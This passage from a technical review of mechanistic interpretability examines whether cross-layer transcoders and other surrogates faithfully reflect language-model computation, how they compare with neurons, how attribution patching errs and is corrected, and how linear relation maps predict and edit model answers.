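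Lange and colleagues trained a CLT with 32 features per layer on all 16 possible inputs. With enough sparsity pressure, it reproduced both layers' outputs perfectly using eight features in the first layer and none in the second. Four of the eight each activated for one of the four inputs that make the whole expression true, and wrote the intermediate values and the final answer at once. The other four activated when one of the XORs was false, and cancelled the corresponding intermediate values. Separate transcoders for each layer were just as accurate and did find the second step. Their second-layer features read only e, f, g and h, and were active only when the expression was true.

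The missing step shows up in the derivatives. At (1, −1, 1, −1), a small increase in e raises i by the same amount, so the true derivative is 1. The CLT's prediction of i doesn't depend on the second layer's input, so its derivative is 0. An intervention also exposes the difference. If e is set to 0 between the two layers, the true value of i falls from 1 to 0, but the CLT still predicts 1. This suggests that penalizing the Jacobian at each layer, taken with respect to that layer's own input, would discourage the shortcut, though there seems to be no published test of this.

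### Why sparsity rewards the shortcut

The shortcut needs fewer active features. When the expression is true, the original network has three active neurons, two in the first layer and one in the second, but the CLT has only one active feature. Once that feature is active, writing to another layer adds little or nothing to the sparsity penalty.

A TopK CLT doesn't penalize extra decoder vectors, because TopK limits only the number of active features. The penalty used with JumpReLU depends on the length of the single vector formed by joining all of a feature's decoder vectors. If a feature writes a vector of length 1 to each of nine layers, the joined vector has length 3, whereas nine separate features that each write one of those vectors would have a total length of 9. The tanh in the penalty further reduces the effect of extra layers on the penalty for features that are already strongly active.

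CLTs have up to tens of millions of features, so they have room for shortcuts in the form of many moderately large lookup tables. Size could still rule out some shortcuts, because a shallow network can need many more units than a deep one. A lookup table for the AND of ten XORs would need 1,024 features like the four above, while the two-step network needs 21 neurons. Lange and colleagues accept that lookup may be infeasible for more complex computations.

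Shortcuts are also hard to distinguish from the merging of repeated features, which CLTs are meant to do. If a later layer transforms a value that an earlier layer computed, the CLT should keep both steps. Lange and colleagues suggest checking whether the two layers write in different directions, as they do in the XOR network. A stronger test is to block the later layer from reading what the earlier one wrote. This breaks the behavior if the later layer depends on the earlier one's result, but should not if both layers are just contributing to the same feature.

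### Evidence from GPT-2 and Gemma 2

To look for the same tendency in a real model, Lange and colleagues trained a CLT and a set of separate transcoders on GPT-2 small, using 100 million tokens and 10,000 features per layer. Both averaged about 12 to 15 active features per layer. In the CLT, the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers. The separate transcoders, which they also trained jointly, had similar numbers across layers. So the imbalance comes from the CLT and not from the activations.

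They also compared attribution graphs for Gemma 2 2B, made with a public CLT and with separate public transcoders, on memorised passages, hand-written prompts and ordinary sentences. For each graph, they added up the positive edges into the most likely output token, layer by layer from the first. The total grew steadily with depth for the separate transcoders, whereas almost all of it came from the first two layers for the CLT.

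Both results fit the theory, but neither shows that the CLT skipped a real step. A CLT that correctly merges repeated features would also move activity towards early layers, and its early features can have direct edges to the output because they write to late layers. In preliminary evidence from two public CLTs, Shabalin and Piotrowski found that the more a feature writes to later layers, the less it resembles any neuron in the layer it reads from, with correlations between −0.59 and −0.93 across the layers tested. They take this as a sign that the cross-layer connections are unfaithful, although a feature could be faithful without resembling a single neuron.

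### Two accounts of a software licence

The most detailed case from a real model concerns the MIT licence, a short legal text included with much open-source software. After "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", Gemma 2 2B predicts "sell" with near certainty. Lange and colleagues asked whether this prediction comes only from looking up the memorised word or also from what the model has learned about grammar in general.

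The separate transcoders suggest that the model uses both memorisation and general grammar. One group of late features promotes forms of the word "sell". Another is active in lists of present-tense verbs and promotes more of them. The second group isn't specific to licences. It was active at the expected place in 11 of 20 new prompts that contained such lists, and in none of 20 control prompts. When the researchers steered against these features with moderate strength, the model predicted "selling" instead of "sell". The same intervention on a made-up licence moved the prediction towards words such as "publishing". They conclude that general grammar stays active while the model recites the licence, and that memorisation adds a small correction.

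The CLT graph also has a feature that promotes "sell", but most of that feature's input comes directly from features in the first two layers that identify particular tokens or are always active. The researchers found no counterpart to the verb-list features. Someone who had only this graph would conclude that the model had simply memorised the text.

The steering results support the first account, because weakening the verb-list features changed the original model's prediction in the way their labels suggest. A surrogate without such features can't explain this. But this is only one case, and Lange and colleagues concede that the true computation is unknown. The model might use a shallow lookup here, in which case the intermediate steps would be artifacts of the separate transcoders. Olah's example shows that ordinary transcoders can also go wrong on repeated text, although the error in that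 case was memorising too much.

### Possible fixes for cross-layer transcoders

Lange and colleagues think the most promising fix is to add up the lengths of a feature's decoder vectors instead of measuring the length of the joined vector. Writing to nine layers would then count as 9 instead of 3. They had not tried this, but a practitioner who tried it on Qwen 3 models saw little difference in how active features were distributed across layers. The change also widened the range of decoder lengths, which made the tanh penalty harder to calibrate. The trial was small and informal, but it suggests that penalizing extra decoder vectors more heavily may not be enough.

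Another option is to let each feature write only to the next few layers. In an 80-layer model, a limit of five layers would cut the number of decoder matrices from 3,240 to about 400, so training would also take much less compute. The limit would rule out only long jumps, so it would change nothing in the XOR network, which has just two layers. Lange and colleagues also suggest rewarding features whose activations follow those of real neurons, or penalising large differences in activity between layers, though this penalty could force the CLT to learn spurious features for layers that do very little.

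### Does a wrong mechanism matter if the predictions are right?

Some researchers object that the XOR result doesn't yet show any harm. One critic asked for inputs on which the CLT and the original network give different outputs, and suggested trying values other than 1 and −1. This critic thinks an unfaithful surrogate matters only if it leads to wrong predictions about behavior on new kinds of input. Another reader asked why the number of steps should matter if a one-step CLT could compute the function correctly.

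The reply was that faithfulness requires more than accurate outputs. Two models could multiply any pair of numbers correctly, one by repeated addition and the other by the method taught in school. Their outputs would always match, but a description of how the first works would be wrong about the second. On this view, the purpose of a CLT is to show how the original network solved the task, and accurate outputs are only a means to that end.

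The XOR network shows how much these two standards can differ. A CLT could have four features of the form ReLU(±(a − b) ± (c − d) − 3), one for each choice of signs. Their sum equals i for every input with coordinates between −1 and 1, not only for the 16 training inputs. This CLT would pass the critic's suggested test anywhere in that range, and its Jacobian from the network's inputs to i would also be correct, except exactly where the slopes change. It would start to fail on more extreme inputs, such as (1.5, −1.5, 0, 0), where i is 1 but the features sum to 0. The CLT that Lange and colleagues trained may have different weights and fail on less extreme inputs.

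Yet wherever i is positive, the same CLT would wrongly predict that changing e between the layers has no effect on i. So if "new inputs" includes changes to internal activations, the XOR shortcut also fails the critic's standard. If it includes only new text, a surrogate can meet the standard and still mislead anyone who plans to edit the model. Similarly, the two multiplication methods give the same products, but changing an intermediate result would affect them differently.

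Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, define mechanistic faithfulness without using a surrogate. They split the network's weights into many small components that add up to the original weights, and look for the few needed on each input. The split is mechanistically faithful if removing any combination of the unneeded components, wholly or in part, doesn't change the output. Training includes combinations chosen to cause damage, because a random choice might miss the harmful ones.

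This definition is of little use for judging a transcoder, because a transcoder's inactive features already output zero, so removing them changes nothing. Even the memorising feature for p would satisfy the definition. The requirement that the components add up to the original weights rules out such replacements. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that when a surrogate has a different form from the network, it is hard to predict how the network will behave on a new distribution or what an edit to its weights will do. They have so far applied their method to a language model with 67 million parameters.

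## Measuring surrogates in real models against the original neurons

Nobody knows the right units for describing a real MLP block, but its neurons are at least parts the block uses, and they need no extra training. Shabalin and Piotrowski asked what transcoders add beyond these neurons. At each token, they kept only the most active neurons, usually between 32 and 128, and set the others to zero. This turns the block into a narrow transcoder. They treat each gated neuron as two features, one per sign, so the 10,240 neurons in one layer of Gemma 3 4B give 20,480 features. Each feature's encoder direction is the neuron's up row plus or minus its gate row, and its decoder vector is the neuron's column of W_down with the matching sign.

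### Matching features to neurons

For each transcoder feature, Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for a neuron with a similar encoder direction and decoder vector. If both cosines exceed a threshold, usually 0.6 or 0.7, they call the feature a neuron feature. The threshold is a judgement call, but in most transcoders these features form a visibly separate cluster. Chance can't explain the cluster, because in the 2,560 dimensions of Gemma 3 4B, the best match between a random vector and 20,480 others would have a cosine of only about 0.08.

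Similar weights don't guarantee similar activity, so another test checked how well a neuron's activation predicts when the matching feature is active. Across 238 pairs with similar decoder vectors, the median AUC was 0.977. (AUC is the probability that the neuron is more active at a random token where the feature is on than at a random token where it is off, so 0.5 is chance.) Predictions were poor for most pairs whose encoder cosine was below 0.7, which supports requiring both the encoder and decoder vectors to match. Neuron features are typically active about a third as often as their neurons, so they behave like narrower versions of those neurons.

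Neuron features make up a much larger share of activations than of the dictionary. Two thirds of the way through Gemma 3 4B, they were 8.9% of the features in one public transcoder and 63.8% of the activations. In the 27B model, the figures were 37.1% and 82.8%. With the stricter threshold of 0.7, their share of activations in the second half of each model ranged from 14% to 59% across the 13 public transcoders. In most models, the share was lower in the first half.

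### Each feature's share of the Jacobian

A transcoder's Jacobian is the sum of dᵢeᵢᵀ over its active features. Shabalin and Piotrowski split this sum into neuron features and the rest, and compared each part with the exact Jacobian on 64 texts of 128 tokens. At layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the alignment was about 0.3 for the full transcoder, the same for the neuron features alone, and about 0.05 for all the other features together.

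If the two parts are at right angles to each other, rescaling and adding them can give an alignment of at most √(0.3² + 0.05²), or 0.304. The other features could therefore hardly improve the match, even at the ideal strength. The 0.05 isn't a sixth of the total, because alignments can't be summed.

The late layers of six public transcoders for the 4B, 12B and 27B models showed the same pattern. However, the score of 0.3 is typical only of the better transcoders. In another comparison at layer 22, alignment ranged from 0.20 to 0.30 depending on the transcoder.

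When Shabalin and Piotrowski kept as many neurons at each token as the transcoder had active features, the pruned neurons aligned better than the transcoder, by 0.1 to 0.2 in late layers. The comparison favors neurons in two ways. The exact Jacobian is a sum of one term per neuron, so the pruned version consists of terms from the matrix it is scored against. A gated neuron's input direction also adapts to the token, while a transcoder feature's encoder vector is fixed. Still, it was not obvious beforehand that a few dozen neurons out of 10,240 would supply so much of the Jacobian.

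The rank limit introduced earlier shows how much room for improvement there was. If s₁ ≥ s₂ ≥ … are the singular values of the exact Jacobian, no matrix of rank k can have an alignment with it above

√(Σᵢ≤ₖ sᵢ² / Σ sᵢ²)

With singular values of 3, 2, 2 and 1, the limit for k = 2 is √(13/18), or 0.85. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that pruned neurons came much closer to this limit than transcoders did in late layers, so low rank can't be the main reason for the transcoders' low scores there. Higher rank may still help, as mixtures of linear transforms align better. The limit may also be higher than a transcoder can reach, because the best matrix can use new directions at every token, while a transcoder is restricted to a fixed dictionary.

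### Stability across training runs

If the other features reflected something in the model, we would expect a second training run to produce them again. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of layer 22 transcoders that differed only in their random starting point. They counted a feature as recurring if the other transcoder had a feature with similar encoder and decoder vectors, with both cosines above 0.7.

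| Transcoder | Features | Recurring | Neuron features | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 32,000 | 9,800 | 8,100 | 7,600 |
| TopK | 256,000 | 20,400 | 14,200 | 12,600 |
| TopK | 1 million | 22,000 | 11,500 | 10,500 |
| JumpReLU | 262,000 | 67,000 | 13,000 | at most 13,000 |

In the smaller TopK transcoders, most recurring features are neuron features. Making the dictionary about 30 times larger only doubled the number of recurring features, to roughly 20,480, which is the number of features the signed neurons would give.

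The JumpReLU transcoder doesn't fit this account. At least 54,000 of its features recur without matching a neuron, and Shabalin and Piotrowski don't explain why. Most of the public transcoders in the study also use JumpReLU, so their features that don't match a neuron may not be accidents of training. But a feature that recurs isn't necessarily faithful. Olah's memorising feature, for example, would probably recur because it comes from the data and the sparsity penalty.

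Part of the instability in the TopK transcoders comes from features that training barely changed. The encoder vectors of neuron features ended up nearly at right angles to their random starting values, but the other features still had a median cosine of 0.48 with theirs. In a JumpReLU run, most active features moved far from their starting values. When the researchers instead started the encoder vectors at neuron directions, 92% still had a cosine above 0.5 with some neuron after training, compared with 11% normally. With 32 active features, this initialization raised Jacobian alignment only from 0.225 to 0.238. A surrogate can therefore have many encoder vectors that resemble neurons and still respond quite differently from the block.

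### Accurate outputs and accurate predictions

On approximation error, transcoders are clearly better than pruned neurons. On Gemma 3 4B, untrained pruned neurons did worse than always predicting the block's average output, probably because this model normalises the output afterwards. Shabalin and Piotrowski then added one trained linear correction per layer:

ŷ = W_recon y + b

where y is the pruned neurons' output. They trained W_recon and b to reduce both the output error and the KL divergence between the modified model's next-token predictions and the original's. The KL divergence fell below that of the transcoders, but the output error remained substantially higher. Adding a linear path from the block's input, and then a small correction for each neuron, reduced the output error further without improving the predictions. The pattern held across the other models.

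Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that some of what transcoders learn improves the outputs without affecting the model's behavior. The comparison is not quite even, because the neurons' correction was trained on the model's predictions and the transcoders had no such correction. The neurons' advantage might shrink if the transcoders got one too. W_recon has about 6.6 million entries per layer in Gemma 3 4B and no labels, so it is as opaque as the linear term in a skip transcoder. But lower error also didn't mean lower KL divergence between transcoders trained on the same target. The transcoder that started from neuron directions had a higher error than the ordinary one (0.209 against 0.195) but a lower KL divergence (1.16 against 1.29).

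Transcoders also represent some narrow concepts that single neurons don't. Shabalin and Piotrowski took 1,500 common word pairs, such as "social security", and found the transcoder feature and the neuron in the first six layers that best detected each pair. They checked whether the text that most activated each one contained the pair. In Gemma 3 4B, it did for 75.6% of the transcoder features and none of the neurons. The advantage depends heavily on the transcoder's training method. On Qwen 3 4B, a Matryoshka transcoder scored 21.7%, an ordinary TopK transcoder 2.6%, and neurons 0.6%.

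Neurons are a strong baseline for broader concepts. On 113 classification tasks, including sentiment and programming languages, the best single neuron did slightly better on average than the best single transcoder feature in all eight models tested. In a separate test, a language model had to tell which of two units had been active on a piece of text. It did about as well with neurons as with transcoder features when given examples of only each unit's strongest activations, but worse with neurons when the examples covered the whole range of activations.

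When Gemma 3 4B is prompted to translate the Russian word for "red", three relevant neurons activate at layer 22. One also responds to "transparent", one to colors in general, and one to similar-sounding words such as "ted". A TopK transcoder has two features that respond strongly only to "red", and their decoder vectors are approximately weighted sums of a few neurons' output vectors. One of these decoder vectors has a cosine similarity of 0.73 with the closest neuron's output vector and 0.85 with a combination of four. Shabalin and Piotrowski treat this as preliminary evidence that transcoders can separate the meanings of polysemantic neurons, though they are unsure whether the model itself represents such features.

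### Circuits made of neurons

A circuit is a small set of units that accounts for a model's behavior on a task. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, looked for circuits in Llama 3.1 8B using sentence openings such as "The secretaries near the cars", where the verb that follows has to agree with the subject. They ranked neurons by their estimated effect on the model's preference for the right verb form, kept the top ones, and fixed all the others at their average activation. When they kept about 200 neurons, the model retained almost all of its preference. Fixing those 200 neurons instead removed nearly all of it.

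SAE features did no better at this circuit size. Earlier studies had found neurons much less efficient, and Arora and colleagues give two reasons. Those studies used the coordinates of the block's output in the residual stream, which have no special meaning, instead of the activations inside the block. Using output coordinates made the circuits about 100 times larger. The earlier studies also used a different method to estimate each neuron's effect.

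Activation patching measures a unit's effect directly, by replacing its activation with its value on another prompt and running the model again. Doing this for every neuron takes too long, so researchers often estimate the effect by multiplying the change in activation by the gradient of the output. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) replaces the true gradient with a frozen one, which treats the attention weights, the normalisation divisors and part of each activation function as constants. It adapts layer-wise relevance propagation, an older method that passes a score backwards through a network while keeping the total score constant.

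Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared estimates from true and frozen gradients with activation patching on 100 pairs of prompts where the model has to name the recipient of an object. For MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, the correlation with patching results was 0.006 using true gradients and 0.956 using frozen ones. The gain was much smaller for attention outputs.

A less accurate derivative can give a better estimate here because patching makes large changes. In the earlier SiLU example, the frozen coefficient at z = −2 was 0.119 and the true slope was −0.091. Raising z to 0 raises the output by 0.238. The frozen coefficient predicts exactly this rise, 2 × 0.119, while the true slope predicts a fall of 0.18.

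Gated blocks need one more rule, the "half rule". Take the neuron from the earlier example, with g = 2, u = 3 and an activation of 5.28. With only the sigmoid frozen, at 0.881, the activation is 0.881gu, and its gradient is 2.64 times the gate row plus 1.76 times the up row. Multiplying this gradient by the input gives 2.64 × 2 + 1.76 × 3, which is twice the activation. The half rule therefore halves the gradient, which attributes 2.64 to each row. If the rows are at right angles and equally long, the halved gradient has a cosine of 0.996 with the true gradient, compared with 0.47 for Golden's frozen gradient. It is less than half as long as the true gradient, so it approximates a neuron's input direction well but its sensitivity poorly.

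Arora and colleagues also traced connections between neurons. They held the MLP blocks in between constant so that each connection counted only direct effects. Keeping over 80% of the preference required about 100,000 connections, still far too many to read. For the question of which city is the capital of the state containing Dallas, their method selected 257 neurons, and they picked 23 of these by hand. The 23 fell into groups with roles such as "Texas" and "say a capital". In most of 50 similar questions, changing the strength of a single "say a capital" neuron could switch the top answer from the capital to the state.

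Neurons were again competitive with SAEs in Gemma 2 2B and 9B, but less so in very small models. In Pythia-70m, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues found that about 100 SAE features explained most of the model's performance on verb agreement, while about 1,500 neurons explained only half of it, even with frozen gradients. The choice of coordinates may account for some of this difference.

Arora and colleagues compared neurons with SAEs, so their sparsity results don't show whether neurons match transcoders. Shabalin and Piotrowski made that comparison with attribution graphs, using the same frozen gradients for the neurons. With 10 to 100 active units per token, graphs from Google's public Gemma transcoders traced more of the output back to the prompt than neuron graphs did, but graphs from TopK transcoders did not.

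A small circuit that preserves performance can also misrepresent how the model works. The forum post *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* gives several lines of evidence that circuits from models trained to have few nonzero weights did this, and warns against judging circuits only by size and task performance. Neuron circuits avoid approximation error, but fixing thousands of other neurons at their average values is a large intervention.

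### A model whose units are known

In the small language model that Korznikov and colleagues trained on children's stories, only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP block are active at any token. These neurons are good reference units because people can understand most of them. Given a written description of a neuron, a language model correctly predicted whether that neuron was active on new text 86.6% of the time, compared with 60.5% for an ordinary transformer with the same loss and 50% for guessing. On 15 of 16 prompts, 50 or fewer neurons were enough to keep at least 95% of the probability of the right word, and the median was 12 neurons.

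As described earlier, a transcoder recovered the true output vectors better than an SAE did (average cosine 0.709 against 0.465). The SAE did poorly even though its assumptions held exactly, since the block's output is a sum of eight vectors from a fixed list of 8,192. The transcoder also did better with 4 active features (0.661 against 0.378), with 16, and with Matryoshka training (0.559 against 0.365).

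The transcoder recovered input directions less well, with an average cosine of 0.564. The alignment of two outer products is the product of the cosines between their corresponding vectors, so a feature's Jacobian term probably has a typical alignment of only about 0.4 (0.564 × 0.709) with that of the closest neuron, even though this transcoder's outputs were almost perfect. This is a rough estimate, because the average of a product can differ from the product of the averages, and the best matches for a neuron's input and output vectors may belong to different features.

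Shabalin and Piotrowski found something similar in a real model. They trained a gated MLP to imitate a block of Gemma 3 4B, with the same form and number of neurons, and it recovered 72.6% of the original neurons at the 0.7 threshold. A network with half as many neurons recovered 28.2%, and one with a quarter as many recovered 6.3%. Even the smallest network they trained, with an eighth as many neurons, left only 15.2% of the output variance unexplained.

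### Interpreting a low alignment

A low alignment shows that the surrogate and the block respond differently to small changes around the tested inputs. If the rank limit is well above the score, sparsity alone can't explain the difference. One then shouldn't treat the surrogate's derivatives as the block's. Shabalin and Piotrowski provide good evidence of this for the late layers of the Gemma 3 models.

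The alignment test is only first-order, so a surrogate that scores poorly on it may still predict the effects of larger changes correctly. Suppose a component has many outputs, each depending on its own input and rising in steps. The slope is 0 for nine tenths of each step and 10 for the rest. A surrogate that copies every input has a slope of 1 everywhere, which is the correct average. Its alignment with the component at a typical input is 1/√10, or about 0.32, but it predicts the effect of a change of one whole step exactly. Real blocks may not be this jagged, but finding out requires a test with larger changes. Shabalin and Piotrowski note that their alignment measurements leave out such tests. In a separate arithmetic study, however, the features that copy neurons were the ones with strong effects when removed.

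A low score also doesn't show that the features that don't match neurons are meaningless, because neurons may be the wrong reference. Korznikov and colleagues trained a dense block with 1,024 neurons to imitate their sparse block of 8,192. It left 7.8% of the output variance unexplained, and each of its neurons mixed about 150 of the sparse block's units. One neuron combined units for body parts, verbs after "they", the words "again" and "in", and expressions of time. If a researcher had only the dense block, and their transcoder recovered the sparse block's units perfectly, few of its features would match a neuron. The transcoder's Jacobian might also align poorly with the dense block's, since the dense block responds in ways that the sparse block did not.

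The alignment results also come from dense models with 1 to 27 billion parameters and from transcoders for single layers. Many newer models are mixtures of experts, whose MLP layers route each token to a few of many small blocks. One layer of Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B has 131,584 neurons, so a transcoder with 262,144 features has only about two per neuron, just enough to copy its positive and negative activations. When Shabalin and Piotrowski trained a transcoder on such a layer, it represented only 25.6% of the neurons. They recommend against using transcoders with fewer than four features per neuron, which in practice rules out most mixture-of-experts models.

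## Using each description to predict and make interventions

Researchers use these descriptions to predict the effects of slightly changing an activation, removing a feature, or replacing a feature with its value on another prompt. They also use them to design edits that should produce a chosen output. In every case, the result is evidence about the original model only if the researcher makes the change in that model.

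For a small input change δ, the exact Jacobian J predicts an output change of Jδ, and the finite-difference check described earlier tests this prediction in the original model. A surrogate's Jacobian gives a prediction in the same way, but confirming that prediction in the surrogate shows only that the researcher differentiated the surrogate correctly.

Removing or replacing a feature is a larger change, so even an exact derivative can mispredict its effect. The Jacobian did predict the effect well, however, when Farnik and colleagues subtracted 1 from JSAE features. Removing the feature inside a surrogate is a poor test of the original model, because the surrogate's weights determine the result. In the XOR network, for instance, the cross-layer transcoder does not capture the effect of changing an intermediate value.

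To design an edit, the researcher uses the description to find an input change that should produce the desired output. If the edit works in the surrogate, the researcher has solved the surrogate's equations. An edit that works in the original model is useful, but it supports the description less than an accurate prediction would, because many different edits can produce the same output.

### Attribution patching

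Suppose a component has activation a on one prompt and a + δ on another. Let M be a number computed from the model's output, such as the log-probability of the right answer. Activation patching measures M(a + δ) − M(a) directly, and attribution patching is the faster estimate from the true gradient:

estimated effect = ∇M · δ

One backward pass gives this estimate for every component. Activation patching would need 2.7 billion runs to cover every neuron and position in Chinchilla 70B on a 1,024-token prompt (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024, *AtP*).

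Attribution patching's estimate fails where a nonlinearity is saturated (its slope is almost zero). For example, an attention head that attends to two positions gives the first a weight of sigmoid(s), where s is the difference between their scores. At s = 6, the weight is 0.998 and the slope is 0.0025. If s is −2 on the other prompt, patching lowers the weight to 0.119, a change of −0.878. Attribution patching multiplies the slope by the change in s, so it predicts a change of only 0.0025 × (−8) = −0.020. Kramár and colleagues found many false negatives of this kind in Pythia-12B among queries and keys, the vectors from which attention heads compute their scores.

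The slope can also overestimate an effect. At s = 0 the slope is 0.25, so the predicted effect of raising s to 6 is 1.5, about three times the true change of 0.498. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) found that estimates were typically about twice the true effect and explained only 27% of its variance.

The estimate also depends on which prompt supplies the gradient. At s = −2 the slope is 0.105, so the predicted effect of raising s to 6 is 0.84, close to the true 0.878. Computing the estimate from both prompts will often reveal when the effect is far from linear.

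A linear estimate can also fail when a component's direct effect on the output nearly cancels its indirect effect through later layers. Suppose the direct effect is +10 and the indirect effect is −9, so the true total is 1. If the linear estimate makes the indirect effect 10% too large, at −9.9, the estimated total is only 0.1, and the researcher may discard a component that matters.

### Repairing the estimate

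To handle saturated attention, Kramár and colleagues recompute the attention weights exactly and use the gradient only for the computation that follows. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less compute than two runs of the model.

One correction for cancellation sets the gradient through one layer to zero, repeats this for each layer in turn, and averages the absolute values of the resulting estimates. Suppose the model has 12 layers and a single later layer carries a component's whole indirect effect. Zeroing the gradient through that layer gives an estimate of 10, zeroing it through the component's own layer gives 0, and zeroing it through any of the other ten leaves the estimate at 0.1. The correction divides the sum by 11 instead of 12 to compensate for the component's own layer, so the result is 1.0. This matches the true effect exactly only by coincidence, but the component no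 longer looks negligible.

Kramár and colleagues then run activation patching on the highest-ranked components. This removes false positives but can't find components the ranking missed, so they also patch random groups of the remaining components to estimate how large a missed effect could be.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, take a more general approach. They add the next term of the Taylor expansion:

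estimated effect = ∇M · δ + ½ δᵀHδ

H is the matrix of second derivatives of M. Writing it out would be impractical, but one extra backward pass gives the product Hδ. If δ is large, they divide it into several steps and recompute both terms at each one. For the change from s = 6 to s = −2, the estimates are:

| Method | Change in attention weight |
|---|---|
| Activation patching (the true change) | −0.878 |
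| Attribution patching | −0.020 |
| One second-order correction | −0.098 |
| Five second-order steps | −0.920 |
| Gradient halfway, at s = 2 | −0.840 |
| Exact recomputation of the weight | −0.878 |

A single correction hardly helps here because the curvature at s = 6 is as uninformative as the slope. The halfway gradient does well because it is measured on the steep part of the curve. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) also found that halfway gradients came close to the true effect of replacing a whole activation vector.

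Zhang and Wang tested their method on models with up to 9 billion parameters. They measured the average error on the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects:

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One correction | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, naming a recipient | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Pythia-410M, naming a recipient | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
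| Llama 3.1 8B, recalling facts | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |

One correction helped in 13 of the 14 combinations of model and task. The exception was Pythia-410M, where the change was too large for a single step. Errors on factual recall remained high with every method. Integrated gradients, an older technique that was used here to average the gradient over ten points, did no better on the smaller models. The output may change too abruptly along the path for a few steps to capture it.

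Most of the error comes from nonlinear steps after the patched component. When Zhang and Wang corrected for a neuron's own curvature alone, the error exceeded 750%, worse than with no correction.

A large ratio of the second-order term to the first-order estimate is a sign that the estimate may be inaccurate. In the sigmoid example, the ratio is about 4. On Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 flagged 40% of components, including 89% of those with errors above 50%. About a third of the flagged components had errors that large. One attention head in GPT-2 ranked 7th by true effect but 27th by attribution patching. Its ratio was 1.32, and the second-order correction moved it up to 12th.

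The warning fails for piecewise linear functions. At (1, 2), the earlier component f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) has second derivatives of zero, so the ratio is 0. But lowering x₂ to 0 changes the output by −1, while the predicted change is −2. Splitting the change into five steps gives −1.2, because the later steps use the slope beyond the bend. Several steps are therefore safer than a single correction for transcoder and SAE features with ReLU or TopK.

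### Estimating a relation and inverting it

Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, used averaged Jacobians to describe whole relations, such as the one between a country and its capital. Let s be the residual stream vector at the country's last token in a middle layer, and F(s) the final vector from which the model predicts the capital. They approximated F by

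F(s) ≈ βWs + b

W is the average Jacobian of F over eight countries, and b is the average of F(s) − J(s)s. The prompt for each Jacobian included the other seven examples so that the model would use the right relation.

Without the factor β, the predicted changes were too small. Hernandez and colleagues compared pairs of subjects and found that the final vector changed about 4.2 times as much as W predicted for countries and capitals, and 2.5 times as much for athletes and their sports. They attribute this to normalisation, which doesn't pass on changes in a vector's length. The total change between two subjects is the sum of the slopes along the path between them, so the slope must be steeper between subjects than at the subjects themselves, as in a sigmoid that is saturated at both ends.

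They used one value of β for each model, 2.25 for GPT-J, although the shortfall differs between relations. With this value, the map's top token matched GPT-J's for 59% of new subjects on average across 47 relations, up from 43% with β = 1. For capitals, the match rate was 84–87%, depending on the prompt's wording. For company CEOs, no linear method they tried exceeded 6%, even though GPT-J itself got many of the names right.

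A linear regression trained on the same eight examples was less accurate than the Jacobian method for every type of relation. Each Jacobian supplies a full matrix, but eight input-output pairs are too few to determine a matrix with millions of entries. So the Jacobian method has a clear advantage when examples are scarce, but regression might catch up with more data.

To change an answer, Hernandez and colleagues inverted the map. Suppose the model knows that Miles Davis plays the trumpet, and the researcher wants it to answer "guitar". Let o be the final vector for Miles Davis and o′ the final vector for a guitarist. The edit to the subject's vector is

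Δs = W†(o′ − o)

W† is an approximate inverse that uses only the largest singular values of W. Suppose W multiplies one direction by 2 and another by 0.01, and the desired changes along them are 1 and 0.05. The full inverse gives steps of 0.5 and 5, so most of the edit goes into a direction that barely affects the output. Dropping the small singular value leaves only the step of 0.5. When Hernandez and colleagues kept more than about 256 singular values, their edits of GPT-J became less successful, but the accuracy of the map's predictions stayed stable.

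With the edits applied to the original model, GPT-J gave the new capital in 92–94% of cases, and the average success rate across all relations was 81%. Inserting the real vector of a subject with the desired answer produced a similar pattern of success across depths. Inserting o′ directly was less effective, so the edit does more than write the answer into the residual stream.

The edits succeeded more often than the predictions, but this doesn't mean the map is more accurate than the 59% indicates, because an edit succeeds if the desired token comes first, even if the final vector is far from o′. The researchers also chose the layer and the number of singular values separately for each relation to maximise success. The formula for Δs also leaves out β. Under the corrected map, the edit should be divided by 2.25, but edits of that size were too weak, so the scale that best predicted answers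 wasn't the best one for changing them. Edits in deep layers may have weak effects partly because other parts of the network have already read the original subject's vector and pass it on through attention.

Xia and Kalita (2025), in *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models*, tested how much of this accuracy comes from the Jacobian alone by dropping b and β and predicting the answer from Ws. On GPT-J, predictions from Ws matched the model's in 90% of cases for 14 relations between word forms, such as a noun and its plural, compared with 95% for the full map. For other relations, Ws matched in 40% of cases and the full map in 61%. The mean Jacobian thus captures most of what the model does when it changes a word's form, while facts and meanings depend more on the constant term, b. With b included, the best β on their data was 7, so the value of 2.25 doesn't carry over even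 to another dataset for the same model.

Xia and Kalita did not test edits, but they expected the accurate maps to work for editing because Hernandez and colleagues had found a correlation of 0.84 between prediction accuracy and edit success across relations. That correlation fell to 0.74 when Hernandez and colleagues chose the settings for accurate prediction instead of successful editing, so prediction accuracy is an imperfect substitute for testing edits.

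It may be possible to predict which relations can be mapped accurately. In *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026) adapted the Jacobian lens to one type of subject at a time, using the neutral prompt "{} is known for". They recorded how highly this lens ranked the model's answer to a specific question. Across 28 relations on Olmo-3-7B, this score correlated at 0.74 with the accuracy of the relation maps. A relation seems to be easy to map when the subject's vector already contains the answer.

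### Perturbing the features in an attribution graph

Ameisen and colleagues used attribution graphs to generate hypotheses and tested them in the original model. To intervene on a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) feature, they computed the altered MLP outputs once, held them fixed up to a chosen layer, and let the original model run normally from there, except that the attention weights stayed frozen. Adding the feature's decoder vectors at every layer while the model runs would count some effects twice, because later MLP blocks also respond to what was added earlier.

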